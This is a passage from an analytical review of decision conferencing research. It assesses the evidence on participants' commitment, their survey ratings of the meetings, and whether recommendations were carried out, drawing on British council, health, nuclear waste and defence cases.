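The borough council's social services budget was heading for about £55 million in 2000/01. The model's recommended package for saving £10 million would cut residential care for elderly people by 35 per cent, their home care by 29 per cent and services for people with learning disabilities by a third. On the group's own scores, this kept 684 of the existing services' 1,000 points of benefit. The participants were dismayed, but when they tried protecting the hardest-hit groups, they disliked the results even more and went back to the recommended package. The recommendation stayed the same when they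 changed the weights on the criteria.

The consultants' report recorded general agreement, but Wood found that most participants were not committed. Nine of the 12 expressed at least some lack of commitment, although a few of the nine also expressed commitment. Many of them felt that "commitment" was the wrong word, because it suggested a positive attachment to something they could see only as harmful. They meant to keep looking for alternatives.

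Low commitment was a sensible response to a bad set of options, and it does not show that the conference failed. The council later learned that it needed to cut only about £1 million, and people firmly committed to the larger cuts might have found it harder to reopen the question. The case does show that people can see what a choice involves, find nothing better in the model and still hold back.

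Six people felt they had lost power over the decision. One officer objected to how the facilitator chose which suggested numbers to write down, and thought he was trying to please the most powerful political group. In the combined map, shared understanding led to commitment only through other factors, such as keeping control of the decision, feeling part of a team or believing that the outcome was the best available. Wood, Schmidenberg and Pervan (2002), in *The link between computer modelling, shared understanding and commitment in decision conferencing*, reached the same conclusion about one organisation from this research. They found that other factors came between modelling, shared understanding and commitment, and did not find the direct links described in the literature.

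The software found 177 routes from modelling to commitment at the borough council, of which 63 led to more commitment and 114 to less. This does not mean that modelling did more harm than good. As Wood points out, many of the routes are small variations on one another, and the arrows do not indicate how strong a connection is, so one convincing demonstration on the screen could outweigh a dozen minor irritations.

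### A council that committed for other reasons

The district council had £1.4 million to allocate among bids worth some £5 million, which included work on a pier and a swimming pool. All 12 people interviewed expressed some commitment to the resulting list. Seven of them gave at least some sign that the conference had not improved shared understanding, though most of these seven also gave signs that it had.

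Some of their commitment had other sources. Several were relieved to have a decision at all. Others felt loyal to the team, or responsible for having chosen to use a decision conference, and three mentioned that participants had agreed to stand by the result. Wood concludes that commitment and shared understanding can each arise without the other.

Trust in the process was fragile. One officer remembered the facilitator asking whether a score was what people expected, "because if not we'll have to fiddle it". Someone else then asked when the politicians could use their veto. The officer thought some participants stopped trusting the process after that. The facilitator may have meant only that the group should revise a score it did not believe, which is how requisite modelling works, but the remark would have sounded like cheating to someone who took the model for an objective calculation.

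The conference also caused resentment among people who had not attended, and eight of the 12 thought these people saw the process as exclusive. Although the conference had met its objectives, the participants were unlikely to use the process again.

### Who has to be committed

An officer in Wood's study reported in the questionnaire that he was highly committed and cared a great deal about the outcome, but he gave 2 out of 7 to the statement that it was the best bet in the circumstances. His interview made it clear that he was dedicated to his job of carrying out the council's decisions, and would have done so whatever he thought of them. Wood heard much the same from the chief officers at both councils, so high commitment scores from such people are weak evidence of a conference's effect.

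Phillips holds that only individuals can commit resources and be held accountable for a decision, so a group can only advise the person who decides. The district council's conference had this limit written into its objectives. Participants were to agree a list of projects "for recommendation to full Council", and their agreement did not authorise any spending.

Wood reaches a similar position through Elliott Jaques, an organisational theorist who broke with the Tavistock Institute in 1952. Jaques had come to think that groups in managerial hierarchies struggled because group decision-making there was unreal, not because of group dynamics or clashing personalities. He believed that clarifying who was accountable to whom, and with what authority, could quickly change people's behaviour without changing the people. Wood infers that it probably does not matter if some participants are uncommitted,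 because officers have a duty to comply and problems start when roles are unclear.

This is persuasive for officers who only have to apply a budget, but less so for work that a manager cannot easily supervise. A director can order a promotion manager to produce a new campaign in two weeks but cannot order him to make it good. The accountable person and those whose work depends on their own initiative have to be committed. For other participants, it may be enough not to obstruct the plan.

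### Does alignment fill the gap?

Schilling measured alignment and found, in the six case studies in his thesis, that socio-technical decision analysis had helped to create it. The analysts were relatively inexperienced, which suggests that the effect does not depend on gifted facilitators.

Schilling, Oeser and Schaub (2007), in *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?*, separate three kinds of effectiveness. Process effectiveness concerns the quality of the decision process, output effectiveness the quality of the model's results, and outcome effectiveness the long-term consequences. They concentrate on process and output. Alignment therefore gives a client some information about the state of the group after the analysis, but does not show that anyone later did what the group wanted.

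Alignment is still useful because managers whose aims have converged have less reason to undermine each other. This may be most of what an organisation needs when its departments have been pursuing conflicting aims. But people can also converge because they defer to the same boss or have all seen the same median.

### Other explanations

*On evaluating the performance of problem structuring methods* (Rouwette, Vennix and Felling, 2009) reviews a long dispute about how to test methods that combine models with facilitation. The critic Finlay complains that the published cases don't separate the effects of the facilitator, the method and the situation. Colin Eden, who developed one of these methods, replies that a controlled experiment would remove the complexity the methods are meant to handle. Eden's objection is reasonable for experiments in which students solve tidy problems. But without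 any comparison, several other explanations fit Wood's findings about as well as the modelling does.

One possible explanation is that the commitment comes from taking part rather than from the model. A company that put the same people in a pleasant room for two days, with a good chairperson and a flip chart, might get much of the same commitment. In Wood's survey, respondents agreed most strongly that everyone had an equal opportunity to be involved (an average of 6.10), which does not depend on using a computer.

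People may also accept a decision because somebody has listened to them. In a decision conference, the effect of a fair hearing is hard to separate from that of owning the model, because participants make themselves heard by putting their views into the model. The borough council case suggests that ownership is not essential. Several service managers observed without taking part, and Wood describes them as becoming committed by watching and understanding how the group reached its decision. The evidence is weak because she did not interview the observers.

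Authority is a simpler explanation. If a managing director attends for two days and makes clear that the plan will go ahead, subordinates have good reason to call themselves committed. Three people at the borough council said they would implement the outcome if forced to.

Finally, some participants may already have been committed when they arrived. Wood asked people to recall how they felt after the conference but had no record of how they felt before it. She recommends measuring commitment before and after, so that researchers credit the conference only with the change. To separate the model's effect from those of attendance and authority, researchers would also need to compare similar groups that met for as long, with equally skilled facilitators, but built no model.

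The two councils show how much the situation can matter. Both used EQUITY with a facilitator, an analyst and similar numbers of participants, but one group was choosing which vulnerable people would lose services, while the other was choosing what to build. That difference alone could explain why one group was so much more committed. The absence of the borough's councillors on the first day could also have contributed.

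### Making a good decision the goal

Wood concludes that a conference can offer at most three things: the buy-in of those who attend, a case they have all helped to make for the decision, and the confidence that comes from having that case. She calls the case "unassailable", which is too strong, because at the district council the people best placed to attack it had not been invited.

Wood therefore proposes replacing shared understanding and commitment with decision quality as the goal. A participant's commitment depends on their job, their profession and what managers do after the meeting, none of which a facilitator controls. But a facilitator can help a group examine the issue thoroughly, bring out different opinions and make the best decision it can at the time. In the survey, people who thought the outcome was the best bet tended to be more committed to it. Wood considered making an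 obligation to act the second goal, but rejected it because it raised the same problems as commitment.

Her evidence for such a large change is limited. It comes from British public bodies, nearly all of them dividing budgets, and she studied only two conferences in depth. Elected politicians who answer to rival parties may find it harder to commit than the managers of a company. The survey had only four questions about facilitation, which the interviews later showed to be central. She also drew her maps from transcripts, so when a speaker had changed the subject, she could not ask what an idea had led to.

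Participants who think they have made a good decision may be wrong. INFORMS (2009), the professional society for operations research, published a warning that many risk assessment methods seem useful to the people applying them but do not work. The district council may be a small-scale example. Each participant divided 100 points between the criteria, and the facilitator averaged the answers to get the weights. Wood notes that this appears to have been a simple rating of importance. Unless the facilitator also asked about the size of the differences between the projects, the weights had the flaw that swing weights are meant to prevent. All 12 people Wood interviewed were still committed to the list.

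## What participants say about the meetings

Participants' approval shows how they experienced the two days, but not whether the group decided well. The councillors and officers who stood by their list of projects, for example, had probably weighted it badly. Approval still matters because managers who feel a conference wasted their time are unlikely to pay for another. Two surveys, one of conferences at Albany and the other of conferences in Britain and the United States, asked participants for more than an overall opinion. Both used the competing values framework, which sets out eight criteria for a good decision process.

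### Eight criteria from four points of view

Robert Quinn and John Rohrbaugh devised the framework in 1983 to judge organisations, and Rohrbaugh later applied it to groups making decisions. People who want different things from a meeting could each come away with a different opinion of it. Suppose a hospital board is deciding whether to close a ward. One member wants a clear argument that leads to a prompt decision, while another wants to see every admission figure first. A third thinks the nurses should help to decide. A fourth worries about how the town will react and wants to be able to change course.

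The framework gives each point of view one criterion for the process and one for the decision that comes out of it.

| Perspective | What people who hold it value | The process should be | The decision should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Logic directed at goals | Goal-centred | Efficient |
| Empirical | Thorough use of evidence | Data-based | Accountable |
| Consensual | Participation and agreement | Participatory | Supportable |
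| Political | Flexibility and acceptance by outsiders | Adaptable | Legitimate |

In Chun's account, the four perspectives form the corners of a square, with the rational opposite the consensual and the empirical opposite the political. People who favour one perspective tend to neglect the opposite one, so a manager who prizes logic and speed may forget to consult those who have to carry out the plan. Circumstances also affect which perspectives people favour. They care less about participation and complete data when time is short, and when the future is very uncertain, they rely less on tightly regulated analysis and more on flexibility.

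A 1984 study that Chun cites gives the four perspectives some independent support. Dan Zakay asked 145 industrial managers what made a decision good, and their answers to 25 questions fell into four clusters much like those of the framework. The clusters accounted for about two thirds of the variation. But the framework has no rule for weighing its eight criteria against one another, and none of them is about whether the decision turned out well.

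### The Albany survey

McCartt and Rohrbaugh (1989), in *Evaluating Group Decision Support System Effectiveness*, analysed 114 questionnaires from 14 conferences held at Albany between 1982 and 1985. The successful conferences differed from the others most in whether participants believed that the group had reached a decision.

This is plausible, since participants have given up two days to settle something. It also suggests that a better understanding of the issue may not be enough to satisfy them, at least at Albany, where the aim was consensus. But cause and effect could be reversed, because people who enjoyed a meeting may be more likely to say that it decided something.

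Participants may also have been wrong about whether their group had made a decision. If Phillips is right that only an accountable individual can commit resources, some may have thought they had made a decision when their director thought they had given advice. Rohrbaugh also led the group that ran the Albany conferences and had helped to create the framework, so the survey was not independent. With only 14 conferences, it would be hard to separate the effect of reaching a decision from other differences between the conferences, such as how difficult the problems were.

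### Chun's survey

Chun surveyed participants in 22 conferences. Peterson ran five of them in the United States, the LSE's Decision Analysis Unit ran 12 (11 under Phillips and one under Wooler), and Hall ran five at ICL. The clients included Westinghouse, two television companies, IBM, a food manufacturer, a regional health authority and the LSE itself. Ten were for parts of ICL, and one of those was about how to market decision conferencing.

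The questionnaire went to the 245 participants whose addresses were still available, and 142 (58 per cent) replied. They compared their decision conference with a conventional meeting their organisation might hold on similar issues, using a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 4 meant that the two were the same, 5 that the decision conference was slightly better, 6 better and 7 much better. Scores below 4 favoured the conventional meeting in the same steps.

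Eight questions covered the criteria of the framework. Four more asked about learning, a sense of challenge and accomplishment, and the numbers of alternatives and criteria the group had considered. The averages were as follows. (The columns for individual facilitators leave out the one reply from Wooler's conference, and there are no scores from Peterson's groups for the numbers of alternatives and criteria.)

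| What participants compared | All | Peterson (57) | Phillips (60) | Hall (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful learning experience | 5.96 | 6.18 | 5.92 | 5.67 |
| Number of criteria considered | 5.74 | – | 5.83 | 5.58 |
| Adaptable, creative process | 5.70 | 5.93 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Number of alternatives generated | 5.67 | – | 5.82 | 5.38 |
| Clear and rational process, justifiable decisions | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.49 | 5.08 |
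| Worth the time and effort | 5.53 | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Ample opportunity to contribute | 5.37 | 5.72 | 5.28 | 4.75 |
| All relevant information considered | 5.30 | 5.70 | 5.02 | 5.13 |
| Challenge and accomplishment | 5.23 | 5.56 | 5.22 | 4.50 |
| Decisions accepted by others affected | 5.16 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Clear who was accountable for each action | 4.88 | 5.44 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Agreed actions implemented | 4.66 | 5.00 | 4.51 | 4.25 |

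All 12 averages are above 4 for every facilitator. On average, participants thought the decision conference was clearly better as a learning experience, but less than slightly better at getting agreed actions carried out.

The people who did not reply might have been less enthusiastic. For the true average on learning to be only 4, the 103 who did not reply would have had to average about 1.3. Nearly all of them would have had to think a conventional meeting much better, which is hard to imagine. For the true average on implementation to be 4, they would have had to average about 3.1, slightly in favour of the conventional meeting. Non-response could therefore plausibly explain the apparent advantage in implementation, but not the one in learning.

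There was no control group, so participants compared the conference with ordinary meetings from memory, and some may never have attended a similar one. Like Wood's findings on commitment, the ratings don't show how much of the effect came from the model and how much came from spending two days together with an outside chair.

The layout of the form may also have raised the scores. The decision conference was always on the left and the conventional meeting on the right, so a respondent in a hurry could tick down one side. The form had no "don't know" box, so someone who had lost track of the agreed actions might well have marked "same", which would pull the average for implementation towards 4.

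The study's independence is also open to question. Chun wrote the thesis at the LSE and thanks Phillips for his "intellectual contribution to the formulation and development of this study". Respondents were promised confidentiality, but the questionnaire listed Phillips as the contact for further information, so his own clients may have felt that they were reporting to him. ICL, which used and sold decision conferences, partly funded the research.

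Among participants in Phillips's conferences, ICL managers gave much the same ratings as managers from other organisations on 11 of the 12 questions. The exception was the opportunity to contribute, which ICL managers rated at 5.76 and the others at 5.03. If loyalty to a product their company sold had influenced the ICL managers' answers, their ratings would probably have been higher on more of the questions.

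### Better meetings than results

Chun averages the two criteria for each perspective and concludes that decision conferences do better on the rational (5.55) and political (5.43) perspectives than on the empirical (5.09) and consensual (5.02) ones. The method is designed to involve people, and participants gave the opportunity to contribute 5.37. The consensual average is the lowest because they gave the other consensual criterion, supportability, only 4.66.

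Grouping the criteria the other way makes the pattern clearer:

| Perspective | Process | Decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.57 | 5.53 | 0.04 |
| Empirical | 5.30 | 4.88 | 0.42 |
| Consensual | 5.37 | 4.66 | 0.71 |
| Political | 5.70 | 5.16 | 0.54 |

From all four perspectives, participants rated the process higher than the decision, seeing more improvement in how they worked together than in the outcome. The two ratings were almost equal only from the rational perspective, where the question about the decision was whether the meeting had been worth the time and effort. People could answer that as they left the room, while the other three questions about the decision depended more on what happened afterwards or on who would do what.

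The wording of the questions limits what the lowest scores can show. In the framework, a supportable decision is one that people are likely to support when the time comes to carry it out. The questionnaire instead asked whether agreed actions had been implemented, and a plan can have everyone's support and still fail for lack of money. Chun describes the question about learning, which received high scores, as a measure of "enhancement of problem-solving ability". But participants said only that attending was a useful learning experience, and they may have learned about their colleagues or their company without getting better at solving problems.

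The high ratings for the numbers of alternatives and criteria are also impressions, and Chun's comparison of threatened and unthreatened groups gives reason to doubt that the ratings reflect the actual numbers.

Chun explains the low scores for accountability and implementation with Phillips's argument about individual responsibility. A decision conference brings a manager, peers and subordinates together to seek agreement as equals. If the manager alone is answerable for the result, meeting as equals may blur who is in charge, and people may then fail to act. This explanation fits both scores, but so does the simpler one that a two-day meeting can do little about the budgets and workloads people go back to. The thesis's conclusion that implementation "was not improved" also goes too far. Participants thought it slightly improved, though the average was only about 4.4 among the 84 who had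 attended Phillips's and Hall's conferences.

### Three facilitators

Peterson's participants gave the highest average ratings on all ten questions for which he has scores. However, he chose five conferences that he thought had gone well, whereas Chun selected Phillips's and Hall's conferences at random. Peterson's clients were also American, while the others' were mostly British, and people in the two countries may use a rating scale differently.

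Peterson's and Hall's clients also differed in how long after their conferences they were surveyed, according to dates in the thesis's appendix. Peterson's clients received the questionnaire in the summer of 1989, and four of his five conferences had taken place between February and April of that year. Hall's clients received it in February 1990, 19 months after his most recent conference and four years after his oldest. People may remember an old meeting less warmly, or they may know better what became of its decisions. Either way, comparing Peterson with Hall partly means comparing recent meetings with older ones.

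Of the two facilitators, Phillips scored higher than Hall on 10 of the 12 questions. When Chun compared only ICL managers, the largest difference was in the opportunity to contribute (5.76 for Phillips and 4.75 for Hall). But among people who had spent their careers in marketing or sales, the two scored about the same, and the only statistically clear difference was in the sense of challenge and accomplishment.

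Chun traces most of Hall's lower scores to six research and development managers. Five of them had attended the same conference, in February 1986. It may have been a bad meeting, but two engineers who attended rated it higher than the research managers did on 11 of the 12 questions. At one of Peterson's most successful conferences, three people from television news also gave lower ratings than their colleagues in sales and engineering. These groups are tiny, but they show that colleagues can leave the same two-day conference with different opinions.

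The three facilitators' scores fell in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.99 between Peterson and Phillips, 0.88 between Peterson and Hall, and 0.90 between Phillips and Hall. All three scored highest on learning and at or near their lowest on accountability and implementation. Peterson got his lowest score for implementation, although he considered it the most important phase.

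Such a stable order suggests that the profile comes from the method rather than from any one person's style. It could also come from the questions, since people may readily agree that an unusual event taught them something but hesitate to credit any meeting with what happened months later. Asking the same questions about another kind of two-day meeting would help to distinguish these explanations.

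### Large groups and small ones

Designers of electronic meeting systems, which let everyone type at once instead of waiting to speak, expected meetings with a single computer and a facilitator to fail with large groups because only one person can talk at a time. But if taking part makes people more ready to carry out a decision, larger groups should help implementation.

Chun's results depend on the facilitator:

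| Facilitator | Group sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson | 9 to 13 with 26 to 30 | Larger groups gave higher ratings on all ten questions |
| Hall | 9 to 11 with 16 to 19 | Smaller groups gave higher ratings on all 12 questions |
| Phillips | 4 to 8, 9 to 11 and 15 to 18 | Groups of 9 to 11 gave the lowest ratings on seven of the 12 questions |

Peterson's large groups rated the opportunity to contribute at 5.90 and the worth of the meeting at 6.19. Phillips's groups of 15 to 18 also rated both higher than his smaller groups did. People in a group of 30 can evidently feel that they had a fair hearing without each having a keyboard. Hall's larger groups were much less happy. They rated accountability at 3.55 and implementation at 3.91, which means they thought an ordinary meeting was better on both points.

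The ratings do not consistently support the assumption that larger groups help implementation, which Chun sensibly calls premature. Peterson's large groups rated implementation at 5.35 and his smaller ones at 4.58. But Phillips's groups of four to eight rated it at 5.05, and those of 15 to 18 rated it at 4.21.

Chun interprets the pattern as an interaction between facilitator and group size. Peterson said he preferred large groups, and his large groups did best. Phillips preferred groups of seven to 15, which he considered small enough to reach consensus and large enough to include all the main perspectives, but his groups of nine and 11 did comparatively badly.

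A few individual conferences may explain all of these results. Of the 31 people in Peterson's large groups, 18 had attended the conference that Chun singles out as his more successful one. Of the 27 in Phillips's middle-sized groups, 10 had attended his less successful one, a meeting for IBM. Seven of the 11 people in Hall's larger groups had attended the February 1986 conference. With only two to five conferences in each size range, one good or bad meeting can look like an effect of size.

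The statistical tests do not remove this problem, because most of them treat each respondent as independent evidence. People who attended the same conference had the same facilitator, problem and boss, so 18 replies from one meeting are weaker evidence about group size than 18 replies from different meetings. Chun says that using the average for each conference gave similar results. But the thesis contains a great many comparisons, and some results are marked as significant when chance alone would produce them one time in ten, so a number of the reported differences are probably due to chance.

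### Senior people liked it more

Phillips argued in 1984 that most computer systems suit the lower levels of an organisation, where people can follow rules. Higher up, managers have to rely on judgement about problems that are harder to picture. If a decision conference helps people picture such problems, more senior managers should find it more valuable.

To test this, Chun asked participants to place their own jobs on Elliott Jaques's scale of organisational levels and compared the ratings of 77 people from the British conferences.

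| What participants compared | Operations managers (28) | General managers (43) | Top executives (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable, creative process | 5.36 | 5.56 | 6.17 |
| Challenge and accomplishment | 4.79 | 4.91 | 6.33 |
| Clear who was accountable | 4.04 | 4.72 | 5.33 |
| Agreed actions implemented | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.83 |
| Worth the time and effort | 5.39 | 5.19 | 5.33 |

Most ratings rose with seniority, although the most senior people were no more likely than the others to think the meeting worth the time. The largest increase, in challenge and accomplishment, is based on ratings from six executives. At least two of them had attended the same four-person conference, which Chun identifies as Phillips's more successful one. That meeting alone could have raised the scores for both small groups and senior people.

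The comparison between the two larger groups, operations managers and general managers, is more reliable. They differed clearly only on the accountability question. Operations managers averaged 4.04, which means they found decision conferences no better than ordinary meetings for knowing who was responsible for what.

Chun suggests that the model turns abstract problems into something executives can look at. This would explain why they found the process more adaptable and more challenging. It is less convincing for accountability, because senior people hand out the tasks and so are more likely to know who has which one. They may also have commissioned the conference, which would give them a reason to think well of it.

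Participants also divided 100 points among the four perspectives to show what they considered important in any decision. Operations managers and general managers both gave the most points, about 29, to participation by all interested parties, and around 25 each to logic and evidence. The theory behind the survey had implied that operations managers would care most about evidence and general managers most about logic. The six executives gave 32 points to the political perspective and 20 to the rational one. The form described the political perspective as ensuring a "flexible, creative process", so their high score for it does not mean they were preoccupied with power.

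### Coming back for more

In *Experience at IBM with group support systems* (1989), a field study of computer-supported meetings, users rated effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction higher than for work without automated support, and reported saving 56 per cent of the working hours. People who had used the system before gave consistently higher ratings for the effectiveness of the process.

Chun found little difference between people at their first decision conference and those who had attended up to four. This is probably because participants never touch the computer, so they have no software to learn. That is an advantage with senior managers, who are unlikely to put up with several frustrating sessions before a system becomes useful.

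Four of Peterson's clients had attended eight to ten conferences. They rated accountability at 6.50 and implementation at 6.00, while the 15 first-timers rated them at 4.80 and 4.27. Chun suggests, as a guess, that newcomers find it confusing to reach decisions with their boss and subordinates as equals, and that with experience they learn to do this without losing sight of who is accountable.

Selection would produce the same result, because a manager whose first conference achieved little is unlikely to attend nine more. The veterans may therefore be people for whom the method worked from the start. The differences were also not statistically significant. Following the same people from their first conference onwards would show whether their opinions changed.

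### Ratings since the 1980s

Both surveys cover meetings from the 1980s, when a computer that redrew a model in front of a group was still a novelty. Some of the participants' enthusiasm may have been for the technology, and managers used to editing a spreadsheet on a shared screen might be harder to impress.

More recently, Schilling's case studies and Wood's survey found favourable opinions, but neither continues Chun's series. For example, people who agreed with Wood's statement about equal opportunity to be involved may not have thought the meeting was fairer than usual.

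The simulations of 2025 and 2026 had no human participants to rate them, so there is little recent evidence to compare with the older surveys. There is also no basis for assuming that managers today would give decision conferences the same scores.

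## What becomes of the recommendations

Participants in Chun's study gave their lowest rating to whether agreed actions had been carried out. Many may not have known what other departments had done since the meeting. Minutes, accounts and results would be better evidence, but researchers have seldom gone back to collect them.

### What "implemented" can mean

Writers on decision conferencing use "implemented" for at least four different things. The shampoo company's decision to spend more on promotion can illustrate them.

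| Stage | What it would mean for the shampoo company | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan adopted | The managing director approves more promotion | Minutes |
| Money moved | The promotion manager's budget doubles | Accounts |
| Action finished | The new campaign runs | The campaign itself |
| Result achieved | Sales or profits are higher than they would otherwise have been | Sales figures, with something to compare them with |

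Phillips reports that the company had put its strategies into effect within a month. He can hardly mean that they had produced results by then, because the promotion manager had two weeks just to submit a new campaign.

Facilitators do not always find out whether the client adopted a plan. Phillips never learned how Robb Wilmot of ICL spent his £200 million, and writes that this does not matter, because he had watched Wilmot use the model to work out how to move forward. He guesses that Wilmot planned some early research to inform later decisions, since Wilmot did not have to allocate all the money at once. A facilitator who counts the client's clearer thinking as the result has little reason to check what the client did afterwards.

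Even complete records of what happened to the recommendations would not show how much the meeting contributed. Organisations usually call a decision conference when they are under pressure to decide, and many would have done something similar without one. A manager with enough authority can also push a plan through even if the participants disagree with it.

It is also not always good to carry out a plan. Wood lists escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing course of action, among the known failings of groups. Individuals do this too, but the research she cites found that groups do it more often and more severely. A group that carried out every recommendation, whatever it learned later, would have a perfect implementation rate but might waste a great deal of money.

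### How often ordinary decisions fail

Any success rate for decision conferences needs a comparison. The management researcher Paul Nutt studied 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, and reports in *Surprising but true* (1999) that half of them failed. He blames managers who impose solutions, limit the search for alternatives and use their power to put plans into effect.

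Rouwette and Franco summarise his later work on 400 decisions. In most of them, a top manager thought of a solution and imposed it, expecting this to be quick. The process took about 22 months, and organisations adopted only about half of these solutions. When managers explained the problem and let other people help find the answer, the process took about 14 months and organisations adopted about 85 per cent of the solutions. Rouwette and Franco argue that imposed plans do worse because people who feel threatened by them obstruct them, and a manager who has publicly committed to a plan can then do little except commission more analysis, which opponents are unlikely to regard as neutral.

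These figures are encouraging because a decision conference is meant to work like the more successful approach, but they are not about decision conferences. Managers may also impose solutions mainly when they expect resistance, as when they close a factory, and such decisions would meet more of it whatever the approach. A sponsor can also use a conference to promote a solution they already favour. The managing director who wanted a safer product, for example, had made up his mind before he hired Phillips.

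The 14 months also suggest that researchers have asked about implementation too early. Wood and Chun questioned many participants within about six months of their conference. By then a group could have adopted a plan and perhaps moved some money, but many of the actions would have been unfinished.

### Clients who were ready to change

The largest study of why some decision conferences succeed and others fail is *Managerial Openness to Change and the Introduction of GDSS* (1995). McCartt and Rohrbaugh analysed a survey of participants in 26 conferences held by the university's Decision Techtronics Group in Albany. They measured success by how beneficial participants thought the conference had been, and used eight other scales, based on the competing values framework, to measure how well the group had gone about making its decision.

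Flexible organisations that seemed open to trying this kind of meeting reported the most benefit. Rohrbaugh later wrote in *Managerial Openness and the Adoption of Distributed Group Support Systems* (2004) that openness could predict more than 30 per cent of the variation in reported success, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. Conferences also did better when they had fewer participants and when those participants believed they had made important decisions. In Chun's results for Peterson, however, larger groups were more satisfied.

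McCartt and Rohrbaugh explain the importance of openness in terms of mutual adaptation. An organisation has to adjust a new technology to its work, but it also has to change some of its routines to use it. This seems plausible for decision conferences. A company whose departments negotiate their budgets privately with the finance director will gain little from two days of open comparison if the private negotiations resume the following week.

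However, the study measured reported benefit, and people can find a conference beneficial before anyone has adopted its plan. If the same participants judged both the organisation's openness and the benefit, those who enjoyed the conference may have rated both generously. A useful meeting could also make managers seem more flexible than before. If openness does matter this much, some of the credit for successful conferences belongs to the clients, who might have done well with another method.

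Openness is also difficult to measure, as Rohrbaugh found when he studied four online meetings, each lasting several weeks. He compared participants with people who were invited but never joined in. The absentees were more likely to say that organisations need not take risks and that managers provide too little stability, which suggests that they were less open. But they also described themselves as keener to learn new skills and less set in their ways. Rohrbaugh suspects they gave the answers they thought would look good.

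His statistical model used four of these statements to predict who had taken part, and correctly classified 59 of 71 people, or 83 per cent. Guessing that everybody had taken part would have been correct for 53, or 75 per cent. About two thirds of the absentees said they had been too busy.

Hungary was an unusual place to test clients' readiness to change because it was moving from a planned economy to a market one. Vári and Vecsenyi (1992), in *Experiences with Decision Conferencing in Hungary*, describe 26 conferences for manufacturers, service organisations and government authorities, beginning in 1985. In most of the cases they evaluated, participants developed innovative solutions that were widely accepted and that the organisations carried out fully or partly.

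This is the closest the literature comes to an implementation rate, but it is consistent with very different levels of success. If Vári and Vecsenyi had evaluated half of the 26 conferences, for example, seven successes would have been a majority of those evaluated but only about a quarter of the total. "Partly" could mean nearly everything or one minor item. Hungarian organisations also had to change anyway, so some of the solutions might have come about without a conference.

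Vári and Vecsenyi also report that groups had difficulty ranking options by expected utility and using cost-efficiency to divide money, and they attribute this to local social and economic conditions. A committee in London later had trouble with cost-efficiency too.

### When the group sets the model's advice aside

The Newham committee on teenage pregnancy, whose model appeared earlier as an example of a real budget, had good reason to want better value for money. The borough had one of the highest teenage pregnancy rates in the country, and the committee had targets to meet by 2010. Its budget was £490,000, and it expected £254,000 for the following year. (Rouwette and Franco call this a 52 per cent cut, but 52 per cent is what would have been left. The cut was 48 per cent.)

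The affordable portfolio that the model produced in August 2006 would have dropped a specialist nurse, the work on domestic violence and most of the SHiNE services. The committee decided to keep SHiNE, partly with outside money, and planned to monitor the projects' actual effect closely and reconsider them in the next annual budget. Rouwette and Franco state that the committee did not implement the model's recommendations.

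The committee's attachment to SHiNE may be enough of an explanation, but the way the group built the model also gave people little reason to feel bound by it. An earlier session, meant to define the benefits, ended in a rush, and Rouwette and Franco admit that the facilitator probably had too much influence on the result. The committee's coordinator and the facilitators then settled the list of benefits between them. Only four members of the intended team came to the decision conference, and one of them had to leave at three o'clock. Only the coordinator had been involved at every stage. The group had no time for the planned second round of modelling or for the session to think of new options.

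The committee's decision may also have made more sense than a comparison with the recommended list suggests. The model divided a fixed sum of money. If another organisation pays half the cost of a project, the benefit per pound of the committee's own money doubles, and the project may then deserve a place in the portfolio. Finding outside money for SHiNE therefore changed the problem the model had been built to solve.

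Franco interviewed everyone in the team afterwards and concluded that the model had given them a shared language for discussing the issue. One project manager told him, "I certainly haven't had those conversations with the department before." The members also realised that, with limited time and money, they had to concentrate on their core objectives. The committee later took a small action, disbanding its subgroup on support for parents, which had been talking but getting little done. Franco and Lord, who facilitated the conference, have also written together about combining such methods, so interviews by an outsider would have been stronger evidence of the improvement.

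If teenage pregnancies in Newham had then fallen, the national effort might have contributed more than the one-day modelling conference, because the government had required every local authority in England to set up a similar strategy group. To judge the conference by its results, a researcher would need to compare Newham with similar boroughs, and even then it would be hard to separate the conference's effect from that of the committee's other work.

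Health planners face the same kind of decision whenever they take money out of an existing service. Mara Airoldi and colleagues have applied the socio-technical approach to local health budgets in the English National Health Service, and in 2013 Airoldi wrote about working with local stakeholders to overcome resistance to such cuts. This is a demanding use of the method because the patients and staff who lose from a cut can usually see their loss at once, while those who benefit from the money being spent elsewhere may not know it. An agreed plan also needs an organisation that lasts long enough to carry it out. In April 2013 the government abolished primary care trusts, the local bodies that had bought most health care in England, and their successors had to decide what to do with the plans they inherited.

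### When other people have to act

The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management advised the government in July 2006 that Britain should eventually bury its most dangerous waste deep underground, keep it in secure stores until then, and look for communities willing to host the site. The government accepted the advice in October.

Finding a site for deep disposal has been much harder. The first search ended in January 2013, when Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw, although two borough councils in the county wanted to continue. The government began a new search in 2018. Twenty years after the committee gave its advice, deep disposal is still government policy, but Britain has no repository and the waste remains in surface stores.

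The decision conferences dealt with how to dispose of the waste, while the councils were deciding whether it should go under their own county, so this outcome was not a failure of the conferences. A person can believe that deep disposal is the best method and still vote against having it nearby. But Pete Wilkinson's change of mind about deep disposal could only influence a recommendation, not bind a county council, and the case shows how little a committee's commitment can achieve when others control the next step.

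In one case, about military training, a single minister could make the decision. In October 2010 the British defence secretary announced a reform programme that included finding a new location for technical training. Five months later the team in charge asked for help from Catalyze, the consultancy that sells EQUITY. *Practice Summary*, a short account of the project, describes how Catalyze used decision conferencing to help the team and its stakeholders agree on a solution. In July 2011 the defence secretary announced the recommended site and a plan for the army, navy and air force to combine certain kinds of training there.

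The site was Lyneham, an air base in Wiltshire that the Royal Air Force was leaving, and the army's school of electronic and mechanical engineering moved there in 2015. This recommendation led to a minister's decision and then to a move. "A single site" never meant one site for everything, and the air force still trains technicians at its older base at Cosford.

It is less clear how much the conferences contributed. The minister had already committed to reform, so he would probably have announced some location anyway. The conferences may have affected which one he chose, or how readily the three services accepted it. The programme was also supposed to save money and improve training, and the date of a move does not show whether it did.

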